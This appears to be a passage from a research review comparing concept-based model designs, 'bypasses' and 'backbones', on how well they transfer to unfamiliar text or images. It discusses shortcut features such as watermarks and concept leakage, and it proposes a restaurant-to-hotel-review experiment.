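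This is a bypass, because the model can attempt every problem without the entries. The result fits the earlier suggestion that a bypass generalises poorly when its knowledge is narrow. But it is only indirect evidence about transfer, because the test varied the type of problem rather than changing the kind of text between training and testing.

Backbones also struggle with specialized knowledge, as Onoe and Durrett's entity types did in biomedicine, and they have no opaque path to fall back on. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, warns that concepts fixed too early may erase distinctions a model would otherwise have learned, and says it is an open question whether larger models or further training would solve this.

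Some backbones may also transfer better than opaque models, which can learn to rely on accidental features of their training data, such as the photographer's watermark on the horse pictures. A backbone whose units carried only their named concepts couldn't pass the watermark on to its classifier. Leakage weakens this protection, because a unit for "mane" could carry the watermark too. The minimal bottleneck might therefore be more accurate on unfamiliar images, despite being less accurate on familiar ones, but Almudévar and colleagues did not test it on data from a different source.

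None of these studies directly compares how well bypasses and backbones transfer between kinds of text, so Wang and Xie's claim that bypasses generalise worse is unproven. The little evidence from unfamiliar text tends to contradict it. For a direct comparison, researchers could use one encoder and one set of concepts to train a bypass and a backbone on restaurant reviews, then test both on hotel reviews, along with the plain encoder and a version of each design with shuffled concepts. Shani points out that the field has no shared benchmark for comparing concept-based designs that intervene at different stages, partly because researchers developed the designs separately.
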